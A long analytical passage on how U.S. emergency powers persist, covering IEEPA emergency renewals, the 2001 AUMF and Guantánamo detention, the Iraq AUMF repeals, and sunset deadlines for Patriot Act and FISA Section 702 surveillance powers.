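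The yearly deadline still seems to have some effect. Ten of the 32 revocations came on the anniversary or in the week before it, when fewer than one would be expected if presidents had chosen their dates at random. George H. W. Bush ended the Panama emergency three days before he would have had to renew it, and Biden ended the Burundi emergency four days before its deadline. Some of the ten were only replacements, but the pattern suggests that the deadline makes officials review emergencies and occasionally end them.

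The Iran emergency declared in 1995 probably never lapsed, although the Brennan Center considers that it technically did for two months in early 2018. Obama had renewed it for a year on 13 January 2017, a week before he left office, and Trump did not renew it until 12 March 2018. The Center's view assumes that the year ran from the date of Obama's notice. Under the wording in the U.S. Code, an emergency can expire only on the anniversary of its declaration, which was 15 March, and both presidents acted within the 90 days before it. In any case, the sanctions continued throughout.

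### Named governments and categories of danger

Some emergencies concern a particular government or conflict. Others concern a category of danger, such as terrorism or cyber attacks, which no single government or group controls. If emergencies are hard to end because some dangers have no end point, we should expect the second kind to last longer.

The table below covers the 56 emergencies that presidents declared before June 2016, so each has had at least ten years to end. Sorting them takes some judgement. The fourth column includes emergencies that a new one replaced and those whose subject another emergency still partly covered.

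| Subject | Declared | In force in June 2026 | Replaced or partly covered by another | Ended with no replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named country, conflict or armed group | 38 | 17 | 8 | 13 |
| A category of danger | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Gaps in export control law | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Hurricane Katrina and the 2009 flu | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Many of the 13 country emergencies that ended had an obvious occasion for it:

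- **Panama (1988 to 1990).** American troops had removed its ruler, Manuel Noriega.
- **Nicaragua (1985 to 1990).** The Sandinista government had lost an election.
- **Haiti (1991 to 1994).** The president whom the army had overthrown, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, was about to return.
- **UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement (1993 to 2003).** It had agreed to a ceasefire after the death of its leader.

South Africa is the best example of an end condition that worked. In 1986 Congress passed a sanctions law that listed the steps that would lift the sanctions, including releasing political prisoners and repealing central apartheid laws. In July 1991 President George H. W. Bush found that South Africa had taken those steps, and he ended the emergency the same day.

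None of the ten emergencies about a category of danger has ended in this way. Bill Clinton declared the present one on weapons of mass destruction in November 1994, and it absorbed two earlier emergencies about weapons proliferation. In 2019 Trump revoked a 1995 emergency about terrorists in the Middle East, but a broader one that George W. Bush had declared after September 11 already covered the subject. Others still in force include the one on cyber attacks, which no single party could agree to end. Obama declared that emergency in 2015, and Biden later used it for some rules on AI.

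This evidence is suggestive but limited. The ten declarations have led to only six separate emergencies that are still running. If each had the same 13-in-38 chance of ending as a country emergency, all six would still survive about 8 percent of the time. Two later emergencies about categories of danger, the power grid and critical minerals emergencies of 2020, lapsed under Biden. A new president who does not share his predecessor's worry can let an emergency lapse even when the danger is open-ended, at least in the first year.

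An emergency declared over a particular country can last long after the crisis that prompted it. Jimmy Carter declared the first emergency under the act in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. The United States had many other disputes with Iran, and the old declaration was a convenient basis for sanctions over them.

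The Sudan emergency is similar. Clinton declared it in 1997 because of the conduct of Omar al-Bashir's government. The United States lifted most of the sanctions in 2017, and the Sudanese army overthrew Bashir in 2019. But the emergency was still in force when civil war broke out in 2023, and Biden expanded it. In 2014, Obama ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 order on Iraq but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it again in May 2026.

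The end of an emergency can also be temporary or incomplete. Presidents ended emergencies over Nicaragua, Libya and Burma but later declared new ones. Biden ended the Zimbabwe emergency in March 2024, after 21 years, but the same day the Treasury sanctioned Zimbabwe's president under a worldwide emergency on human rights abuse and corruption. Part of an emergency about one country therefore continued under an emergency about a type of danger.

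### How yearly renewals add up

How long an emergency power with a yearly expiry lasts depends on how often the president renews it. If each renewal happens with probability *p*, the chance that the emergency lasts exactly *n* years is *p*^(*n*−1) × (1−*p*), and its expected life is 1/(1−*p*) years. If presidents renew 95 percent of the time, an emergency lasts 20 years on average. At 98 percent, it lasts 50 years. To bring the average down to two years, presidents would have to refuse half of all renewals.

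The dates in the Brennan Center table allow a rough estimate of the actual annual renewal rate. Excluding the six unclear cases, the emergencies had been in force for a combined total of about 860 years by June 2026, and 38 had ended. That is one ending for every 23 years in force, or a renewal rate of about 96 percent. In 13 of those endings, another emergency covered at least part of the same subject. Without them, there was one ending for every 34 years, or a renewal rate of about 97 percent.

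The formula assumes that the chance of renewal is the same every year and for every emergency, and neither assumption is true. But it shows how an emergency can become effectively permanent without anyone deciding to make it so, if each president in a long series has only a small chance of ending it.

Renewal is so common partly because it is easy. In September 2024, Biden used a short notice, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, to renew the emergency that Bush had declared after September 11. His reason was that "the terrorist threat continues". The act does not require the president to show that the threat is still unusual or that the powers have done any good. Congress does not have to vote, and hardly anyone outside the government notices.

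Ending an emergency is harder. The president may have to release frozen assets and give up leverage over a hostile government, and opponents can call this a reward for bad behaviour. If things then go wrong, he alone must defend the decision. Obama ended the emergency on Burma in October 2016, after a civilian government had taken office. The following year the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. The army seized power in February 2021, and Biden declared a new emergency within ten days.

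### Are these emergencies just routine sanctions?

Arguably, this matters less than it seems, because most of these emergencies are sanctions programmes, which are called emergencies only because IEEPA requires it. An American can live under 47 of them without noticing. Congress could repeal IEEPA or write sanctions into ordinary law, and its failure to do so suggests that it is content with the arrangement.

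The record in Congress largely supports this. Although overriding a veto is hard, a member can introduce a resolution to end an emergency with almost no effort. Yet the Congressional Research Service found that nobody introduced one against an IEEPA emergency until the 2023–24 session, more than 45 years after the law passed. It looks much more like Congress accepted these emergencies than that it was powerless to end them. The fact that the sanctions emergencies have lasted is therefore weak evidence that presidents hold on to extraordinary powers against the will of Congress.

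The same rules also govern emergencies that have nothing to do with sanctions. The September 2001 declaration, which let the president call up military reservists, is now 25 years old. Diamond writes that nearly 100 emergency provisions need no justification beyond the declaration itself, and that until recently presidents mostly kept those powers for real crises. But in the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside IEEPA as any other president this century had issued in a whole presidency. These included orders under a national energy emergency. The count is crude because it covers every executive order and proclamation containing the word "emergency" or "emergencies", but the increase is very large.

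By accepting the sanctions emergencies, Congress has also kept in place a system in which renewal is practically automatic. A president who uses that system for a domestic purpose can renew an emergency just as easily and has the same protection from Congress.

### What the Supreme Court limited in 2026

In early 2025 Trump declared an emergency over the trade deficit and invoked emergency powers against drug trafficking. He then used IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country, the first time a president had used the law this way. At one point the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Small businesses and twelve states sued.

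On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The law lets a president "regulate" imports, but it never mentions tariffs or duties. The government could not point to any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The same phrase in IEEPA covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing.

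Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices also argued that Congress must speak clearly when it hands over a power this large, even in an emergency statute. They added that if the government were right, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to settle the case.

The ruling limits what a president can do with IEEPA, however serious the emergency, but not when he can declare an emergency or how long he can keep it in force. The United States had run a trade deficit every year for about half a century, so the deficit was an odd thing to call an "unusual and extraordinary" threat. The government argued that courts could not review the finding that it was one, and the justices decided the case without ruling on that point. Similarly, Truman lost control of the steel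 mills in the steel seizure case of 1952, but the emergency he had declared stayed in force.

Other courts have been reluctant to fill this gap. According to Diamond, they often treat a direct challenge to a declaration as a political question that judges should not decide. He argues that they should examine the facts more closely when a president seems to be acting in bad faith. Closer review might expose an emergency that was a pretext from the start, but it would be harder to use against one that began with a real threat and went on for decades, because a judge would have to decide when the threat had become too small to justify the emergency.

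Trump ended the tariffs on the day of the ruling. On 24 March 2026 he renewed the trade deficit emergency for another year.

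## The war on terror: force and detention without a defined end

On 14 September 2001, Congress passed a law that let the president attack those responsible for September 11, and the government later relied on it to hold people for years without trial. Governments cannot normally do either of these things, so the law works as an emergency power even though it is separate from the emergency that George W. Bush declared the same day. Presidents have renewed that emergency every year since, whereas the law does not need to be renewed.

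### What Congress authorised

The core sentence of the *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001) allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or persons that "he determines" planned, authorised, committed or aided the 11 September attacks, or harboured those who did. The stated purpose is to prevent future acts of international terrorism against the United States by the same nations, organisations or persons.

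The sentence names no enemy or country and has no expiry date. In 2001 everyone understood it to mean al-Qaeda, which had carried out the attacks, and the Taliban, who governed Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaeda's leaders. But the law lets the president decide whom it covers. The closest it comes to an end condition is the prevention of future attacks, which is as impossible to certify as Truman's "lasting peace".

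Congress also waived the one general time limit that might have applied. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress has authorised the operation. The 2001 law states that it counts as such an authorisation.

The Bush administration asked for authority to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States, but Congress insisted on a link to September 11 (Vladeck and Daskal, 2013, *After the AUMF*). According to *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* (Goldsmith, 2026), many members believed they were authorising force only against people with a real connection to the attacks. The Senate approved the law by 98 to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. Barbara Lee of California, who cast the only vote against it, called it a blank cheque.

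### Groups that did not exist in 2001

The idea of "associated forces" loosened the link to September 11. The phrase does not appear in the 2001 law, as Human Rights First points out in *Authorizing the Use of Force Against ISIS*. The Pentagon used it in 2004 to define whom it could hold at Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba where it had opened a prison in January 2002. Barack Obama's lawyers then applied theories they had developed in the Guantánamo cases to air strikes and raids, according to the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation.

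Under the standard definition, which Jeh Johnson gave in 2012 when he was the Pentagon's chief lawyer, an associated force is an organised armed group that has entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and is fighting the United States or its coalition partners. Some such rule is sensible, since without one an enemy could put itself beyond the law by splitting in two or changing its name. But the rule also lets the list of enemies grow without another vote in Congress.

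In 2014, Human Rights First's *ISIS, Shabaab, and al Qaeda in India* listed al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgency in Somalia, among five official al-Qaeda affiliates. It noted that none of the five had existed on September 11 and that al-Shabaab had never attacked the United States. An account in Just Security, an online law journal, describes serious doubts about whether the 2001 law covered the group, since perhaps only some of its leaders belonged to al-Qaeda and its aims may have been mainly local. *United States Expands Military Operations in North Africa* (2017) records that the government resolved these doubts in December 2016 by classifying all of al-Shabaab as an associated force.

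Justifying force against the Islamic State (ISIS) required a longer argument. ISIS had once been al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, but al-Qaeda disowned it in February 2014 and the two fought each other in Syria, so it was hard to say that ISIS was fighting alongside al-Qaeda. The Obama administration argued that the group had been at war with Americans since 2004 and that its split from al-Qaeda did not end that war.

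Officials accepted that the authority had limits. In the *Annual 1264 Report on Legal and Policy Framework* for 2019, the government stated that the 2001 law did not cover an organisation merely because it was a terrorist group. It listed the groups covered as al-Qaeda, the Taliban, ISIS, al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's branches in Yemen, North Africa and Syria, and some smaller groups in Afghanistan. American forces fought all of them that year except the North African branch.

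### Where presidents have used it

*The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Savell, 2021), the most recent full count, reports that presidents had cited the authorisation for activities in at least 22 countries by 2021. These include countries such as Djibouti and Georgia, where American troops were supporting or training others, so the figure is not a count of wars. Savell also counts 85 countries where the United States ran what it called counter-terrorism operations between 2018 and 2020, but that figure covers activities well beyond those that presidents justified under the 2001 law.

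The authorisation is still in use, though on a smaller scale. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), which covers 2025, cites it for detention at Guantánamo, operations against ISIS and al-Qaeda in Iraq and Syria, and strikes on two ISIS sites in north-western Nigeria on 25 December 2025. However, the report's summary bases the Nigeria strikes on the president's constitutional powers instead.

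Those constitutional powers were the only domestic authority it cited for much of the year's other fighting, including the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites, strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, and attacks on alleged drug traffickers in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Article II of the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and recent presidents have read this as allowing a good deal of force without asking Congress.

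### Holding prisoners until the war ends

Detention poses the hardest problem for an authority with no defined end, because when a prisoner's release depends on the war ending, somebody has to decide whether it is over. A government can stop bombing a country without making that decision.

The law of war allows an army to hold captured enemy fighters until active hostilities end, to keep them from returning to the fight. They need not have committed a crime, so they have no sentence to serve and no fixed release date. In a war between states this is usually tolerable, because the war ends and the prisoners go home. The United States had returned nearly all of its German prisoners by mid-1946, about a year after Germany surrendered, though it handed many of them to Britain and France for further labour.

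The Supreme Court considered detention in the war on terrorism in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). Yaser Hamdi was an American citizen captured in Afghanistan in 2001. The government accused him of fighting for the Taliban. His lawyers argued that Congress had not authorised indefinite detention. Five of the nine justices held that the 2001 law authorising military force allowed the government to detain him, because holding prisoners is a normal part of using force. The Court also required the government to give him a fair chance to contest the facts.

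Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of those five, acknowledged that Hamdi might spend the rest of his life in detention if the government did not consider the war won for two generations. The government had conceded that the conflict was unlikely to end with a formal ceasefire. O'Connor relied on an understanding from earlier wars that the power to detain lasts as long as the conflict. She wrote that "that understanding may unravel" if the practical circumstances of a conflict were entirely unlike those of the wars that shaped the law. She did not have to say when that would happen, because American troops were still fighting the Taliban. The government released Hamdi later that year after he agreed to give up his citizenship, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Looking Back*.

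In December 2011 Congress wrote the same end condition into statute, confirming that the military could detain members of al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces until "the end of the hostilities" authorised in 2001. Neither this statute nor the 2001 law defines that end.

Moath al-Alwi, a Yemeni held at Guantánamo since 2002, asked the courts to rule that O'Connor's understanding had unravelled. A federal appeals court refused in 2018, on the grounds that the hostilities had not ended, however long they had lasted. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2019. Justice Stephen Breyer, who had joined O'Connor's opinion fifteen years earlier, wrote in an accompanying statement that al-Alwi faced "the real prospect that he will spend the rest of his life in detention" because of his status in a conflict a generation earlier. The present conflict, Breyer added, might differ substantially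 from the one Congress had in mind. He thought the Court should decide, in a suitable case, whether such detention was still lawful. Vladeck's *Bonus 99* (2024) describes Breyer's central role in the Hamdi decision and his later concerns about it. Breyer retired in 2022 without the Court having taken such a case.

A review board approved al-Alwi's release from Guantánamo around the end of 2021, and the government sent him to Oman in January 2025. Neither step required a court or official to declare the war over.

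### How the prison emptied

Most of the prisoners left Guantánamo through decisions about individuals. The United States has imprisoned 780 men and boys there since 2002, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Faces of Guantánamo* (2026). About 240 remained when Bush left office in 2009, 41 when Obama left in 2017, and 15 when Joe Biden left in January 2025. There were still 15 in July 2026, according to Crawford's *Guantánamo's "legal black hole" remains US headache* (2026).

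Courts briefly gave prisoners at Guantánamo a way out. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the prisoners had a constitutional right to challenge their detention. Federal judges ordered 32 releases over the next two years, but appeal rulings then largely ended such releases, according to Close Guantánamo's *End 24 Years Of Injustice* (2026). The campaign group calls the appeal rulings politically motivated. Since then, nearly everyone who has left has been released through administrative reviews that no court can check.

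Under the system Obama set up in 2011, a board of officials asks whether holding a prisoner is still necessary to protect against a "continuing significant threat" to the United States. Officials could at least try to judge whether a particular man was still dangerous, and this replaced the question of whether the war was over, which nobody could answer.

Some evidence suggests that case-by-case review makes releases safer. By around 2020, American intelligence agencies had confirmed that about one in five detainees released before Obama took office had returned to militant activity, compared with about one in twenty of those released afterwards. The later group had had less time to return, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the reviews.

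But the reviews can lead to release only if the government acts on its own findings. Early in 2026, three of the 15 remaining prisoners had approval to leave but were still there, by Close Guantánamo's count. Three more were "forever prisoners", whom the government had neither charged nor approved for release. The other nine had faced charges before military commissions.

One of the forever prisoners is Abu Zubaydah, a Palestinian who was arrested in Pakistan in March 2002, when he was 31, and is now 55. The United States first suspected that he belonged to Osama bin Laden's inner circle. According to Crawford, it later conceded that he was not a member of al-Qaeda and had no part in the September 11 attacks.

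### Attempts to say when the war would be over

In a speech at the Oxford Union in November 2012, Johnson made the most serious official attempt to define an end to the war. He said that war must be "a finite, extraordinary and unnatural state of affairs", and predicted a "tipping point" at which the United States would have killed or captured so many leaders and members of al-Qaeda and its affiliates that the group could no longer attempt a strategic attack on the country. The armed conflict would then be over, and the police and intelligence agencies would deal with whoever was left.

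This condition tied the end of the war to a level of danger, but Johnson did not say how the danger would be measured or who would measure it. Including the affiliates also made the condition harder to meet. *Obama's AUMF Legacy* (Bradley and Goldsmith, 2017) describes how, in the first fifteen years after the attacks, nearly all of al-Qaeda's original leaders were killed, captured or driven into hiding, while new affiliates formed in several countries and ISIS emerged. The group that Congress had authorised Bush to fight, narrowly defined, was close to the tipping point, but Johnson also counted the affiliates, so each new one moved that point further away.

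Tess Bridgeman, a former White House lawyer, examines this effect in a book on perpetual war by Rosen, Dudziak and colleagues. In international law, an armed conflict with a non-state group exists only where the group is organised and the fighting is reasonably intense. If a government adds together its fighting with associated and successor groups, the total can still count as an armed conflict after the fighting with any one of them has died down. Bridgeman objects to the government's habit of combining groups this way in the detention cases without any clear limit.

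In May 2013 Obama said that "this war, like all wars, must end" and that he hoped to work with Congress to narrow the 2001 law and eventually repeal it. Sixteen months later he was relying on the same law to bomb ISIS in Syria. Goldsmith and Moyn (2021), in *Does Biden Really Want to End the Forever Wars?*, observe that he went on to expand what he had criticised as "a perpetual war".

The White House's *1264 Report* (2022) states that the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021, which looked as if it could end some or all of the authority, did not change the legal framework for using force there. The most common explanation for why the war has no end is that nobody can sign a peace. That is true of al-Qaeda, but the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in February 2020, and its last troops left eighteen months later. The 2001 law covers every enemy in a single sentence,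 so peace with one of them does not end any part of it.

Members of Congress and campaigners have proposed several ways to add the missing end condition.

| Proposal | How the authority would end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's draft authorisation against ISIS, 2015 | After three years, though the 2001 law would stay in place | Congress never voted on it |
| Bill by Senators Bob Corker and Tim Kaine, 2018 | No expiry; a review every four years, with the authority continuing if Congress did nothing | Stalled in committee |
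| Coalition of 25 organisations, 2021 | Eight months after Congress passed a law ending it | Congress did not adopt it |
| Bill by Gregory Meeks, 2023 | After four years, unless Congress renewed it | Stalled |
| Bill by Pramila Jayapal and Thomas Massie, 2025 | Full repeal | Stalled |

Meeks's bill was the most thorough of these. According to Greenberg (2024), in *Sunsetting the War on Terror — Or Not*, it named three enemies (al-Qaeda, ISIS and the Afghan branch of ISIS), required Congress to reconsider the list each year, and barred presidents from adding groups by calling them associates or successors. The eight months that the coalition proposed in Win Without War's *Transpartisan Coalition of 25 Orgs to Congress* would have given members time to debate what new authority they needed, if any, much as the two-year delay did before 1978.

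The 2001 law is vaguely worded, and Carlissa Carson, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, told the Washington Times (2025) that its breadth is one reason it has lasted. A law that can cover almost any new jihadist group never becomes obviously obsolete, and a legislator who proposes to repeal it has to explain what will replace it.

### How Congress closed the wars with Iraq

Congress did repeal two other authorisations, both aimed at Iraq. The first, in 1991, let George H. W. Bush drive Saddam Hussein's army out of Kuwait. The second, in October 2002, let his son invade Iraq the following year. Donald Trump signed the repeal on 18 December 2025, as part of a defence bill of more than 3,000 pages.

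According to FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobby group, this was the first time Congress had repealed a war authorisation since the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, the legal basis for the war in Vietnam. That resolution was to expire when the president determined that peace and security in the region were reasonably assured, but no president ever did. Congress repealed it in January 1971, and Richard Nixon kept fighting for two more years on his own authority as commander in chief.

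The Iraq laws were much easier to repeal because their purpose, unlike preventing terrorism, could be fully achieved. They concerned a particular government, which fell in April 2003. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Barrett, members of Congress who asked for the repeal pointed out that the laws were directed at Saddam Hussein's regime and were now obsolete. The conservative Heritage Foundation agreed in *The Day America Finally Closed the Book on the Iraq Wars* that both laws had met their aims long ago.

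Even so, repeal took more than 22 years from the fall of Saddam Hussein's regime. *Formally ending Iraq wars is a victory for the American people* (Young and Kaine, 2026) calls the laws "zombie war declarations". Before the repeal, presidents used them for purposes that had little to do with Saddam. Obama cited the 2002 law as an additional basis for fighting ISIS, and Trump's lawyers cited it to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020.

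The House voted several times to repeal the 2002 law, and the Senate did so in 2023, but the two chambers did not agree on a final law until the Senate unexpectedly accepted an amendment by unanimous consent in 2025, as Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) recounts. As in 1978, Congress found it easiest to take away a power that nobody was using. The Biden administration had already told Congress that no current operation depended solely on the 2002 law, and American forces in Iraq went on fighting ISIS under the 2001 law.

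### Whether wartime ever had clear limits

The historian Mary Dudziak doubts that earlier wars began and ended as clearly as the comparison with Iraq implies. In *War Time* (2012), she argues that Americans wrongly think of wartime as a temporary exception to peace. The Second World War ended on different dates for different legal purposes. Judging by the campaign medals awarded to soldiers, the United States was at peace for only a few short stretches of the twentieth century.

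Dudziak thinks that mistaking wartime for a temporary condition makes exceptional measures harder to criticize, because people accept them expecting the measures to end with the war. If wartime is in fact the normal condition, that expectation is never met. In her chapter of the book on perpetual war, she adds that Americans have lost touch with the wars their country fights, which weakens political restraint.

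This explains much about the years after 2001, when few Americans served and Congress paid for much of the fighting by borrowing. But it understates how much a recognisable end can matter to the people a war affects most. A German prisoner in American hands in 1945 had far better prospects of going home than al-Alwi did in 2019, even though the legal end of the Second World War was untidy.

Defenders of continuing authority argue that the conflict is still going on because armed groups are still trying to kill Americans, and that a country cannot end a war by saying it is tired of fighting. They can point to Obama, who wanted to wind the war down but then faced ISIS, which controlled large parts of Iraq and Syria. A related argument is that a war authorised by Congress is better than one a president fights alone. The legal scholar Michael McConnell, in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency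 at Twenty-Five*, regrets that the extraordinary powers of 2001 have become ordinary, but credits Bush with going to Congress for his most important ones.

Vladeck and Daskal accept that the threat continues but deny that it requires a continuing war. They argue that the president can already use force in self-defence against an imminent attack, and that the police and courts can handle much of the rest. How much this would restrain presidents depends on how broadly they interpret self-defence. In 2025 the government interpreted it broadly enough to cover strikes on drug traffickers.

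Assessments published for the twenty-fifth anniversary differ on how much the 2001 law still matters. Dixon (2026), in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, complains that successive governments have stretched it beyond any reasonable reading to fight a worldwide war. Goldsmith, who worked on these questions in Bush's Justice Department, thinks it is no longer very important because few prisoners remain, some terrorist threats have diminished, and presidents have developed constitutional theories that justify many of the same actions. He adds that Congress has quietly approved and managed the war by other means.

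Both are probably right. The law still supports the detention of the last prisoners at Guantánamo, so repealing it could matter a great deal to them. But repeal would do little to limit wars like the one with Iran in 2026, for which Trump has not cited the law. For this reason, Molly Nixon (2026) argues in *25 Years of the Post–9/11 War Powers Presidency* that Congress should begin by replacing the War Powers Resolution, whose 60-day limit is supposed to apply when a president goes to war without Congress's approval.

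## Counter-terrorism laws that legislatures had to renew

Six weeks after authorising force with no expiry date, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, a law on surveillance and policing. Sixteen of its sections would lapse on 31 December 2005 unless Congress voted to keep them. Britain, France and Israel have also required their legislatures to vote on renewing some emergency powers. These laws are a fairer test of sunset clauses than the yearly notices American presidents use to renew declared emergencies.

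### The Patriot Act's first deadline

In October 2001 the Senate passed the USA PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 357 to 66. Liu (2021) suggests in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* that Congress may have added expiry dates to some provisions out of concern for civil liberties. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks noted the coming deadline and thought "a full and informed debate" would be healthy, according to *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*.

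Congress debated the renewal of the USA PATRIOT Act, and four committees held more than twenty hearings in 2005. In December the Senate refused to end debate on the final bill, on the same day that the New York Times revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been wiretapping people in the United States without court orders. Congress then extended the deadline twice, first to 3 February and then to 10 March 2006, as Yeh and Doyle recount in *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005 (H.R. 3199)*. George W. Bush signed the renewal on 9 March.

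It made 14 of the 16 sections permanent. Congress kept an expiry date on the other two, and on a third power that it had created in 2004:

- **Business records (section 215).** The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) could ask a secret court to order anyone to hand over "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation.
- **Roving wiretaps.** A wiretap order could follow a suspect who kept changing phones.
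- **"Lone wolf" surveillance.** The government could watch a foreigner suspected of terrorism without evidence linking that person to a foreign group or state.

Congress also tightened section 215 a little. The government now had to give facts showing reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant, and one of three senior FBI officials had to approve any request for library, medical or similar records.

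This result fits Berman's complaint that temporary laws win over doubtful legislators who then fail to correct them. Legislators who voted for the act in 2001 because it would expire saw most of the expiring sections become permanent in less than five years. But many of the fourteen sections made permanent were fairly technical, such as rules letting criminal investigators share wiretap material with intelligence agencies. Congress had also heard months of evidence about them, as it had not in 2001. A legislature that examines a power and decides to keep it has used the sunset clause properly, even if critics dislike the decision.

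### How bulk collection of phone records ended

Congress repeatedly extended the three remaining powers, with expiry dates of December 2009, February 2010, February 2011, May 2011 and June 2015. Hardly anyone outside the government knew that since 2006 the secret court had allowed the NSA to use section 215 to collect records of nearly all telephone calls in the United States. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. The legal theory was that the whole collection was "relevant" to terrorism investigations because some of the records in it might be.

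Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who knew about the programme from classified briefings, warned during the May 2011 debate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the law. He could not say publicly what that interpretation was. The Senate voted 72 to 23 to extend the powers for four years.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents that exposed the programme. The next deadline fell on 1 June 2015. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader of the Senate, wanted to extend the powers unchanged. But the House had passed a reform bill, the USA FREEDOM Act, by 338 votes to 88, and a federal appeals court had ruled in May that section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. McConnell could not get enough votes even for a two-month extension. The powers lapsed for a day, and on 2 June the Senate passed the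 House's bill by 67 votes to 32.

The act banned bulk collection under section 215. From the end of November 2015, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the court's approval to obtain those connected to a particular number or other specific search term. The NSA shut down this reduced programme in early 2019.

The public learned of the programme from the leak, and the court ruling would have caused the government trouble in any case. But without the deadline, McConnell could have refused to bring the reform bill to a vote, and the NSA would have continued the programme while it appealed. Snowden's documents had also revealed large-scale collection abroad under a 1981 presidential order, which has no expiry date, and Congress left that almost untouched. The comparison is imperfect, since American politicians care more about surveillance of Americans at home, but it suggests that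 the deadline mattered.

### The lapse of March 2020

The three powers next came up for renewal in December 2019, when Congress extended them for three months. In the week before the new deadline, the House passed a three-year extension with modest reforms. The digital rights group EFF objected that no committee had worked on the bill and that members could not amend it. Instead of the House bill, the Senate passed a 77-day extension on 16 March, one day after the powers had expired, according to FPRI's *The FBI’s FISA Process Is Broken, But It Won’t Be Fixed* (2020). By then Covid-19 was taking up most of Congress's attention, and the House never voted on the Senate's extension.

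In May the Senate passed an amended version of the House bill by 80 votes to 16. Donald Trump, angry that the FBI had used the foreign intelligence law to wiretap a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, threatened to veto it, and House leaders withdrew the bill. A year later, Liu reported that Congress still had not renewed the powers.

This was a large change on paper. The law on business records went back to its pre-2001 form, which covered only transport companies and other common carriers, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities, and car rental companies. The FBI also needed specific facts giving reason to believe that the records belonged to a foreign power or its agent.

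In practice the loss was smaller. Congress had written a grandfather clause into the original law, so the old powers still apply to any investigation that began, or any offence that may have taken place, before the deadline. An FBI investigation into a group such as al-Qaeda can stay open for decades. Officials had also told Congress that they had never used the lone wolf power, and the phone records programme had already closed. As with Truman's emergency in 1978, Congress gave up powers that the government could mostly manage without.

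### Section 702 and the deadline of April 2026

The government relies much more on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 to replace a 2007 law that had lapsed after about six months. It covers all foreign intelligence, not only counter-terrorism, but its supporters defend it mainly as a way to stop attacks.

It works like this:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write procedures for choosing targets, handling the information and searching it.
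2. They submit these to the secret court, which can approve them for up to a year.
3. The agencies then choose their own targets, who must be foreigners believed to be outside the United States. No judge approves each one.
4. American phone, email and internet companies have to hand over the targets' communications.

The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Many of them communicate with Americans, so the agencies collect Americans' messages too. The FBI can search the collected material for a particular American's messages without a warrant, which Congress has long disputed.

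Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012 for five years and in January 2018 for almost six. The April 2024 renewal was much harder. An amendment requiring a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. The Senate passed the final bill 60 to 34, just after the authority expired at midnight. To win over Republican critics, House Speaker Mike Johnson had cut the renewal to two years, so the next deadline fell in April 2026.

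The 2024 law also put the FBI's internal rules for approving searches into statute. Marquis (2025), in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, calls the reforms successful. The FBI reported that its searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The new law explains only part of the drop, because the FBI had adopted most of the rules earlier, after judges and members of Congress complained about abuses. Still, the FBI knew that it would soon need votes in Congress, which gave it a strong reason to improve its record. A renewal deadline gives agencies, as well as reformers, an opportunity to change the law, and the 2024 renewal expanded the surveillance in one respect, by letting the government demand help from more kinds of company.

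Neither side could win by the April 2026 deadline. Johnson failed to pass a five-year renewal, then an 18-month one that Trump had demanded (Michigan Public, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). Congress instead extended the authority to 30 April. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year extension (Bloomberg Government, *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries*, 2026). That bill would have required government lawyers to approve targeted searches about Americans and made deliberate misuse a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. But the Senate would not take up the bill because House Republicans had attached a ban on a government digital currency (WYSU, 2026). On 30 April both chambers agreed to extend the authority by six weeks, to 12 June.

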